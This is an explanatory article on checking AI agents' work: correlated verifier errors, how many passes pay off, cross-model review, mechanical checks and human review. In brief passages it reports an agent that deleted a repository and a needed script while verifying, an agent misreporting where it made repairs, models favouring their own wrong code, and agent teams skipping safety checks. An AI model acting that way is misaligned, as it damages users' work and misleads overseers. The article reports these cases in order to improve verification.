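| Replace the agent's tests with tests that someone else wrote from the request | tests based on a misreading |
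| Use a different model | shared weights if the matrix also shows extra acceptance of own errors, otherwise probably a lax verifier |

The same changes have to keep the number of false alarms about the same. If the verifier also rejects more correct candidates, it may only have become stricter. If none of the changes helps, a person should examine some of the wrong candidates that every verifier accepted. The errors may be hard for anyone to see, or the independent test may be faulty.

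A builder without an independent test can still find some shared errors with a method from Gorbett and colleagues. The builder gives each verifier two opposite claims in separate sessions, for example that the program on port 8182 is a build of the requested version and that it isn't. A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two verifiers that each accept both share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30–78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written verdicts. It can't expose an error when both verifiers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

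## How many verification passes are worth running

A verifier that misses many of the agent's errors can still improve results if the agent fixes more errors than it introduces when responding to false alarms. Whether one pass improves results depends largely on how often the agent was right before the pass.

### Gain and harm from one pass

On average, the agents that Luo and colleagues studied detected 61% of their wrong candidates, repaired 49% of the errors they detected, and wrongly flagged 10% of their correct candidates. The table applies these rates to two better agents.

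| Per 100 candidates | 80 right at first | 95 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Errors repaired | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Right results questioned | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Share of false alarms that would cancel the gain | 78% | 16% |

A false alarm does lasting harm only if the agent "repairs" the correct result and makes it wrong. The last row gives the share of false alarms that would have to end this way to cancel out the repairs. If *w*, *d* and *f* are again the share of wrong candidates, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and *q* is the repair rate, then

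break-even share = *wdq* / [(1 − *w*)*f*].

When 80 of 100 candidates are right, the verification pass is fairly safe, because almost four in five false alarms would have to damage a correct candidate to cancel out the benefit of the pass. When 95 are right, the benefit is gone if one in six false alarms causes such damage.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for estimating the actual share. Eight open models checked and revised their answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. At the first check, the models rejected about 11% of their right answers, and 3.9% of the right answers ended up wrong, so roughly a third of the false alarms turned a right answer into a wrong one. At that rate, the pass in the table would add about three correct results for the weaker agent and lose about two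 for the stronger one. An agent that can run tests may well do less damage than these models, which had no tools to check whether an alarm was justified.

Checking can also do damage even when it raises no false alarm. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work. To prepare for another test, it deleted a code repository, along with a script that the deployment needed. It rebuilt the repository but failed the task, which it had passed without the instructions to verify. A harness can limit such damage by saving a copy of the candidate before the check and restoring it unless the revised version passes a test that the original failed.

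The rates themselves change with the agent, which can move the break-even point considerably.

| Rates taken from | Detection | Repair | False alarms | Break-even share, 80 right | Break-even share, 95 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70% | 24% | 7% | 56% | 12% |
| Average of ten models | 61% | 49% | 10% | 78% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 75% | 8% | over 100% | 23% |

With GPT-5.5's rates and 80 right candidates, the pass would fix more candidates than it broke even if every false alarm turned a right candidate into a wrong one, mainly because GPT-5.5 repairs so many of the errors it detects. But both models were right far less than 80% of the time at first, so builders should measure these rates on their own agents.

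### If the passes erred independently

A builder who finds one pass worthwhile may consider running several and accepting a candidate only if it survives all of them. The share of accepted candidates that are right is then

*r* = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*].

*r* is the pass reliability, *p* is the share of candidates that are right before any check, and *m* is the average chance that a wrong candidate survives every pass. The formula assumes for now that the verifier never rejects a right candidate. The share of candidates accepted is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*, which counts all the right ones plus the wrong ones that survive.

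Suppose half the candidates are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones. After one pass, *m* is 0.3 and reliability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 77%. If the passes err independently, each accepts 30% of the wrong candidates that remain, so *m* is 0.3 raised to the power of the number of passes. Two passes leave 9% of the wrong candidates. Five leave 0.24%, which raises reliability to 99.8%.

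### Why later passes catch less

Passes by the same verifier are unlikely to err independently, because it tends to miss the same kinds of error each time. In a hypothetical set of 200 wrong candidates, 100 contain an obvious error that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and 100 contain a subtle error that it accepts 50% of the time. The first pass accepts 10 of the obvious errors and 50 of the subtle ones, or 30% overall. At the same rates, the second pass accepts one of the remaining 10 obvious errors and 25 of the remaining 50 subtle ones, or 43% overall. The overall rate rises because 50 of the 60 errors left for the second pass are subtle.

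Han (2026) generalises this in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* by giving each wrong answer its own chance *α* of getting past a single pass. For *k* passes, *m* is the average of *α*ᵏ over all wrong answers. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how much *α* varies between answers. It is 0 if *α* is the same for every wrong answer, and 1 if each wrong answer either always gets through or never does.

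Han's main example again assumes that half the answers are right and the false-pass rate is 30%, but with a correlation of 0.3. The table adds acceptance rates and survivor counts calculated with Han's formula.

| Pass | Remaining wrong answers that this pass accepts | Wrong answers left per 1,000 | Reliability | Reliability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
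| 2 | 51% | 153 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 18 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The first verification pass raises reliability by 27 percentage points, the second by about 10 and the fifth by 1.5. After five passes, 4.7% of accepted answers are still wrong, about twenty times as many as would be expected if the passes were independent.

These figures, like Han's other results, come from theory and simulated verdicts, not from tests on real agents. Han chose the spread of *α* because it gives convenient formulas.

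### Errors that every pass misses

Reliability keeps rising slowly in the table because each pass has some chance of catching any remaining error. But if the verifier can never catch some errors, reliability has a ceiling. For example, if the same 20% of wrong answers get past the verifier every time, *m* cannot fall below 0.2, however many passes the harness runs. If half the answers are right, reliability then cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

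With the same verifier, a better agent can reach a higher share of right answers among those accepted. If 80% of its answers are right, the limit is 95%. In both cases, all the passes together can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most five, which is one divided by the share of errors the verifier never catches.

Results from real verifiers suggest that such stubborn errors are common. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a set of mathematics problems in which a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges. If the judges had erred independently and each had accepted half of all wrong answers, only about 14% would have got past that many.

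### When extra passes lower reliability

Each extra pass is also another chance to reject a correct result. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 10% per pass, five passes would reject 41% of correct candidates, or 33 of the 80 in the earlier example. Those rejections use up steps and give the agent more chances to damage its work.

More passes can make the accepted answers less reliable. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and both chances vary from answer to answer.

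| Passes | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers that survive | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 9.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five passes. The sixth accepts about 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones, so the share of right answers falls slightly. In general, another pass helps only if the verifier still accepts surviving right answers more often than surviving wrong ones. Few right answers pass this verifier almost every time, but more wrong ones do, so after enough passes most of the surviving answers are wrong.

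A builder would probably want to stop well before the peak, because going from three passes to five raises reliability by about one point but nearly halves the number of right answers that pass verification.

Taking a majority vote among the passes avoids rejecting a right answer because of one objection. But it can also make the verifier accept a wrong answer almost every time, if a single pass would usually accept it. Suppose each pass accepts every right answer 90% of the time, half of the wrong answers 70% of the time, and the other half never. A single pass then accepts 90% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, while a majority vote over many passes accepts nearly all the right answers and nearly half the wrong ones. If half the answers are right to begin with, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 72% to 67%.

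According to Iyengar, majority voting lowers reliability exactly when *Fₖ*/*F*₁ is greater than *Tₖ*/*T*₁. Here *T*₁ is the share of right answers that one vote accepts, *F*₁ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and *Tₖ* and *Fₖ* are the same shares for a majority of *k* votes. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions, so a builder can't assume that voting is safe because it worked on another kind of task.

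### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

Han shows that two verdicts on each known error are enough to estimate the correlation.

1. Collect wrong candidates that the agent itself produced, as in the previous section's test for a shared blind spot.
2. Run the verifier twice on each one, in separate sessions and with the same instructions. The model's sampling settings must allow its answers to vary.
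3. Calculate *m*₁, the share of all verdicts that accept, and *m*₂, the share of candidates that both verdicts accept.
4. Calculate the correlation as (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / [*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)].

In the invented example with 200 wrong candidates, *m*₁ is 0.30 and *m*₂ is 26/200, or 0.13. Independent passes would both accept 9% of the wrong candidates, so the correlation is (0.13 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.19. The 95% interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.33, so 200 wrong candidates would be enough to show that the passes are correlated, but not how strongly.

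A builder can use *m*₂ directly to decide between one pass and two, since it measures how many errors survive both. By also running the verifier twice on some correct candidates, the builder can estimate how many of them the second pass would wrongly reject.

Predicting what ten or twenty passes would do is much harder. In Han's simulations with 4,000 errors, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.27 for a true correlation of 0.30. But even five verdicts per error could barely distinguish errors that the verifier always accepts from errors that it accepts 97% of the time. In that example, errors that were always accepted capped reliability at 91%, while the others set no cap. Telling the two cases apart took 50 verdicts per error.

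Han knew of no measurement of this correlation on a real agent and verifier. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured a related correlation in rule-based programs that mark mathematics answers. When such a program marked eight answers to the same question, its errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. But the program marked eight different answers rather than one answer repeatedly, and part of the correlation may reflect that some questions are harder than others.

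### Rechecking what hasn't changed

Rerunning a deterministic test on unchanged files adds nothing, because the result is always the same. Coding agents do it anyway, especially when they are told to be certain. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) analyzed 4,644 runs and found that asking agents for maximum certainty added an average of 1.75 tool calls after they had already succeeded, without raising the success rate. One agent reran a test suite six times after it had passed.

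*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running each validation command only once for each state of the code. A harness can enforce this by storing each result with a fingerprint of the files. Tests that depend on timing or an outside service need an exception, because their results can change even when the files don't.

Models also recheck intermediate results while they reason. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined four models' reasoning on mathematics problems, including competition problems. They used GPT-5 to label the steps where a model reflected on its reasoning, then to identify which of those steps rechecked an earlier result. About 85–95% of these rechecks only confirmed the result.

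That figure alone doesn't show that the rechecks were wasteful, since a short check that finds an error one time in ten may be worth running. To test this, Long and colleagues interrupted each recheck as it began by inserting a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. This shortened the reasoning by 11–13% on average but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so some of the rechecks had been useful.

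A more selective version first looked up 30 similar rechecks from earlier problems and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. It shortened the reasoning by 8–9% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. The abstract reports savings of up to 20.3%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to the version that interrupted every recheck. The selective version saved at most 16.8%. These modest savings come from cutting checks inside a model's reasoning, not from cutting a separate pass over finished work.

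### Checking and revising over several rounds

In an agent loop, a rejection usually leads to a revision, so the next pass checks a different candidate. This can overcome the limit on what repeated checks of the same candidate can achieve, because a revision may remove an error that the verifier would have kept accepting. A revision can also introduce new errors.

Samanta and colleagues measured how self-verification changed as their models repeated this cycle. At the first check, the models rejected 55% of wrong answers and accepted 89% of right ones. Over all rounds combined, they rejected 76% of wrong answers but accepted only 75% of right ones. The drop in accepted right answers is probably due in part to selection, because right answers leave the loop once accepted, and those that remain are disproportionately ones the model tends to reject.

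By the end, the models had corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. If those rates held for other agents, the loop would help only when fewer than about 73% of first answers were right. Most of the benefit came from two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which gained 10 to 11 points. None of the other six gained more than 2.4. At the first check, the two OpenAI models caught 85–88% of their errors and accepted about 90% of their right answers.

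Extra rounds can do considerable harm when the verifier is weak. Jin and colleagues gave each of six models five rounds of feedback on 696 medical-image questions. By the fifth round, between 75.9% and 98.5% of the attempts that began with a wrong answer had received at least one "correct" verdict while the answer was still wrong. A harness that stops at the first acceptance would accept most of these wrong answers, because each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points.

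Results on mathematics problems are more encouraging. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a system that alternates between backward and forward verification. Across 1,190 attempts, it corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. With forward checks alone, it corrected 51 fewer and made the same number wrong, so adding a second kind of check was a net gain. Another 27 answers became right but were wrong again by the end. A harness that keeps earlier versions could have recovered these, but only if it had a way to identify the right one.

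Most of the gain in such loops tends to come early. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested another checking method on four models and found that most of the improvement came in the first turn, with smaller gains in later turns. On one model, the method used about 89,000 tokens per problem to reach 72.4% accuracy, while a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer used 36,000 to reach 61.8%.

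### Second reviews of coding work

Extra reviews also bring diminishing returns for coding agents. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model review the finished work once and send back its findings for repair, average accuracy on terminal tasks rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points, depending on the design, and the runs cost 13–25% more. Further rounds of review, or additional reviewers, added at most another 3.5 points. Since that was the best result among several configurations, a second review will probably add somewhat less.

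*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary test with MiniMax-M2.7 in which checking every step was less efficient than checking only the closing steps. In each check, the harness generated several possible next actions and had a model score them before the agent took one. Checking every step solved 76.0% of software repair tasks and cost 2.32 times as much as running the agent without checks. Checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, solved 76.6% and cost 1.29 times as much as running without checks. The difference in success is too small to favour either schedule, but checking the remaining steps nearly doubled the cost without solving more tasks.

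## Choosing a verifier that makes different mistakes

Repeated passes by one verifier soon stop finding new errors, so a builder who can run a second check may do better with a verifier that misses different errors. The choice depends on what each verifier has that the agent lacked.

| Verifier | What it adds | Cost | What it tends to miss | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | a reading of the work without the conversation behind it | one more model run | misreadings and gaps in knowledge that the model repeats | drafts and routine code |
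| Another model | different training | one more run, sometimes at a higher price | errors both models make, and tools too new for it to know | documents, or work by a weaker model |
| Tests from another source | expected results that don't come from the agent | time to write them, then almost nothing | cases without a test, and the test writer's own misreadings | programs and calculations |
| Direct look at the environment | the actual state of files, records and accounts | access and extra tool calls | whether the user wanted that state | changes to files, settings and orders |
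| A person | knowledge of the purpose | minutes or hours of attention | hidden defects in long or technical work | ambiguous requests, matters of taste, irreversible actions |

These options overlap, since a second model can also write tests or inspect files.

### A fresh session and a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the first two options on ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models then reviewed them under ten conditions, with 90 sessions per condition.

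Song scored each review by its *F1*, which combines *precision* (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and *recall* (the share of planted errors that the review found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports ten problems and two of them match planted errors, its precision is 20%. If the work contained five planted errors, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 27%. Low precision or low recall lowers F1, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything.

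| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the session that wrote the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

(Song averaged the F1 of individual sessions, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

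The fresh session beat the original one by only 1.5 points, which chance could easily explain. The reviewer in the fresh session also saw only the finished work, without the user's request that the original session contained, so the comparison changed two things at once. GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh session wasn't statistically significant either.

The gap was larger when two reviews were combined. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 42.7%, a significant difference of 14 points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

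Most of the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from the models' differences, because GPT-5.4 also found more errors by itself. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that wasn't significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). The mixed pair also found fewer than the 64% of errors that two independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found.

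Which verifier did better seemed to depend on the type of work. On code, the fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7% and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 had 42.1% and the Claude session had 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Outside models also raised false alarms by reporting that a real feature or tool didn't exist, probably because it was missing from their training data.

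The records of the Claude reviews may be unreliable. Song, the paper's author, found that they contained no raw model output, only findings that another session had copied into files. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song excluded that run. An automatic matcher decided which findings counted, partly by comparing them with Korean keywords. Twenty of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the matcher may have missed some of their valid findings. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of fresh Claude sessions found 30.0–42.7%, with the highest totals for both in the first run.

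### A weaker reviewer can do harm

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after | Fixed | Broken | Added cost and time per task |
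|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.12, 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.25, 74 seconds |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.16, 50 seconds |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.16, 32 seconds |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that worked and fixed only three that didn't. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with one that failed. The reviewer always had to output a program and had no separate option to approve the draft, which may have encouraged rewriting. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's work was worthwhile, but Claude alone solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, at about half the cost ($0.23 against $0.44). A builder with access to a stronger model should therefore first consider having that model do the work.

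In a smaller experiment, *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models answer 86 competition mathematics problems eight times each and then choose the answer they trusted most. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. Letting a stronger model from another family choose instead raised the share of problems answered correctly by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Those changes amount to three problems gained and two lost, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification across model families, but a verifier from a different family probably won't help much if it is less capable than the agent.

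Even strong models can be poor reviewers of finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected wrong programs that ten coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct program the same agent had written for the same request. The ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs in fresh environments where they could write and run tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
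|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the wrong programs, but it rejected nearly as large a share of the correct ones. The reviewers did this poorly even though they ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews. The agents had tested these programs before submitting them, which removed many of the errors that an ordinary test would reveal.

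Each of the three GPT models also accepted far more of its own wrong programs (68–82%) than of other models' wrong programs (37–52%). They rejected fewer of their own correct programs too, so this looks like a general bias toward accepting their own work. Using a different reviewer would avoid that bias, but no model in the study was reliable enough to be the only check.

### When a cheap verifier falls behind

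A verifier that works well can become worse as the agent improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies systems in which a cheap model answers most questions and a verifier sends doubtful answers to a more expensive model. The paper defines the verifier's "blind spot" as the share of wrong answers it accepts.

When GPT-4o-mini checked school mathematics, the blind spot was 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion. It levelled off among the three largest models. Stronger models probably make subtler errors, as with the coding agents on TerminalBench. A builder who upgrades the agent but keeps the old verifier should therefore measure the detection rate again.

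GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, reduced the blind spot on harder problems from 42% to about 5%, but it raised more false alarms. It rejected 46% of the answers when 39% were wrong, which means it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues emphasise that the system then pays for the expensive model on nearly half of all questions. Most of those rejections were justified, however, so much of the cost comes from the cheap model's mistakes.

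The researchers also retrained a cheap model on the expensive model's corrections, hoping that it would need fewer of them, but it got worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% across the rounds, while the verifier's estimate of it stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance errors in a few answers.

Detecting such a gap requires an independent check of a random sample of delivered results, because counting the verifier's rejections won't reveal it. A sample of 50 would contain about seven errors if the true rate were 14%, but one or two if it were 3%.

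### Tests from another source

The most useful independent tests may already exist. For most of the coding agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied, the most common cause of failure was a change that broke something the request hadn't mentioned. Tests written for earlier work can catch this with almost no extra effort.

In one experiment, researchers put the human-written tests from earlier requests in the repository, where the agent could read and run them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 completed the next request 4–5 percentage points more often. Some of the gain may have come from reading the tests, since they also showed the names and conventions that later code had to follow.

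New tests written from the request are less dependable. When four models wrote tests without seeing any program, a correct human solution passed their tests in only 30–56% of cases. A builder can check new tests by running them on a version known to be correct, if there is one. Otherwise, when a test fails, the agent should compare it with the wording of the request before changing its program.

A test written by someone else can also be too weak. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that required a C program to watch a folder for new log files and save its state so that an interruption couldn't corrupt it. The official test checked the name of the running process, the output files and some totals, so a program in another language with no protection against interruptions could have passed.

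### Looking at what changed

Many agent tasks, such as editing a calendar or changing a setting, don't produce a program to test. For these tasks, a verifier can check the result directly. A screenshot may show edited text that the agent never saved, but reading the file shows whether the change was saved.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier that chooses what to inspect after an agent has finished using a phone or computer. The verifier first explores the application to find where its data is stored, then lists the requirements and checks each one through files, databases or the screen. It can use the agent's claim to have finished as a hint about where to look, but not as proof that a requirement was met. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier gives no verdict.

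The table compares it with a model that judged the recorded run and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. The first three columns of figures give the share of failed runs each method accepted.

| Environment | Model judging the record | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs where VeriCUA gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
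| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA's false-pass rate was at most about half that of either alternative. All three methods and the agents they checked used the same Gemini model, so a verifier with better evidence can detect many more errors without using a different model. The missing verdicts count as rejections here, which lowers the false-pass rate, but VeriCUA didn't just reject more runs regardless of whether they had succeeded. Compared with the model judging the record, it accepted more of the successful phone runs, the same share of the successful scientific runs, and four percentage points fewer of the successful desktop runs.

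The inspection should cover things that were supposed to stay the same. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a verifier that uses new screenshots to confirm that the requested change happened and that protected fields kept their old values. For an online shop, *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs the shopping cart from the log of successful tool calls. It uses a model only for what can't be determined from the log, such as whether a message to the customer was clear.

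### Mechanical checks

A *mechanical check* is a fixed rule that ordinary code applies, such as "this file exists" or "the refund is no larger than the payment". It takes almost no compute, gives the same answer each time, and isn't affected by how confident the agent sounds. The hard part is writing the right rule.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements from an agent that coordinates other agents on a platform the researchers run. Each reported a repair to a particular file. The main check searched that file for the protective code the agent said it had added, and four of the ten failed.

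The code was found for all four repairs that failed the check. In two cases, it was in a different file. In a third, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the check didn't search. In the fourth, a later search found the code where the agent had said it was, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original failure. The agent had given the wrong location at least twice, and the check was at fault at least once.

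Another check required the file's last change to come at or after the announcement. Three repairs failed it, but an agent that makes a repair before announcing it would normally fail this check. A builder should therefore test a mechanical check on known good and bad examples before letting it reject anything.

The six successes show only that certain code was present. The researchers didn't run it to see whether it worked.

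Mechanical checks can't determine whether the agent was asked to do the right thing, or whether it understood what the user meant. Suppose a user tells an agent to send a contract to Maria, and the agent chooses Maria Lopez from an address book that also contains Maria Chen. A mechanical check can confirm that the message was sent, that the contract was attached and that the address belongs to a Maria, even if the user meant Chen. Inspecting the outbox again wouldn't help, and a second model might choose Lopez for the same reason. The user could confirm or correct the choice in a few seconds if the agent showed the full name before sending.

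### What a person adds

Human reviewers have limited time, so they should focus on checks that other verifiers can't do. A person can confirm a recipient in a moment without technical skill, but may spend hours looking for a hidden defect in a thousand lines of code and still miss it.

A person who notices a problem can help the agent without diagnosing it. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 programming requests in a row, each building on the code from the previous ones. The agents delivered a fully working project in 51% of these chains. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, the agents were told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work. Hidden tests identified the failures, so a person who missed some would probably help less.

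Detailed feedback reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. Telling GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling them only that something was wrong. Users should therefore describe what happened if they can, for example "the export button produces an empty file".

Requests that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code, so trying each feature before asking for the next can prevent several later failures.

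Occasional false alarms did little harm in this setting. The researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that some correct work had failed, and about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working. The models without tools in the previous section did far more damage. A user who suspects a fault in testable code can probably say so without much risk.

### Responsibility for checking in a team

When several agents share a task, each may leave the final check to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No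 program could do both on the available data, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less with two less capable models.

Another model read the logs to identify what the agents had done. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The teams' less frequent checking and repair could therefore explain most of the gap, though a statistical adjustment can't prove causation.

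The researchers tried several ways of assigning responsibility.

| Arrangement | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's parts | no reliable improvement |
| Reviewers also consider the safety of the whole system | no reliable improvement |
| Every programmer is responsible for the whole system | no reliable improvement |
| Programmers report safety concerns to the manager | no reliable improvement |
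| Agents share a group chat | partial improvement with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document before the work begins | modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer is responsible for overall safety and may change any file | strong improvement with three of the five models |
| Safety document and one responsible programmer together | about as safe as a single agent, or safer |

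Telling all the agents that they were responsible didn't work reliably, but giving one agent the job and the authority to fix any part often did. The document also seems to have helped, probably by making the agents' decisions more cautious, though it hardly changed how often they tested the program.

On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gaps were smaller, from 3 to 17 points. Combining the document with the responsible programmer was again the most reliable option, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. The link between checking and safety was also weaker. Both scores measure how the agents balanced safety against another goal, so the study doesn't directly show that a responsible agent would find more ordinary bugs.

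A builder can still apply the result with little effort by assigning one agent to test the assembled work, letting it change any part, and reserving steps for both. The harness should confirm from its log that the test ran.

### Matching the verifier to the task

The table below is a starting point for choosing a verifier. The builder should measure detection and false-alarm rates on the agent's own work before relying on any of these combinations.

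| Task | Main verifier | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a program that already has tests | the existing tests, in a copy that the agent can't edit | new tests written from the request by another model or a person |
| Writing a new program or calculation | tests with expected results from an independent source | a reviewer at least as capable as the agent |
| Editing files, settings or records | a direct comparison of the state before and after | a mechanical check that protected items haven't changed |
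| Sending payments or messages, or deleting data | a mechanical check of amounts and permissions before the action | a person who confirms the recipient or target |
| Writing a report or documentation | a capable model from another developer, with access to the sources | a person who checks the claims that matter most |
| Design, tone or an ambiguous request | a person, consulted early | a model that checks any requirements the person can state exactly |
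| Answering many low-risk questions cheaply | an inexpensive model | independent checks on a random sample of delivered answers |
| Combining work from several agents | one agent responsible for testing the whole result | a written safety specification that all the agents receive |
| Confirming that a reported fault is gone | the input that originally exposed the fault, run again | the rest of the tests, to find anything the repair broke |
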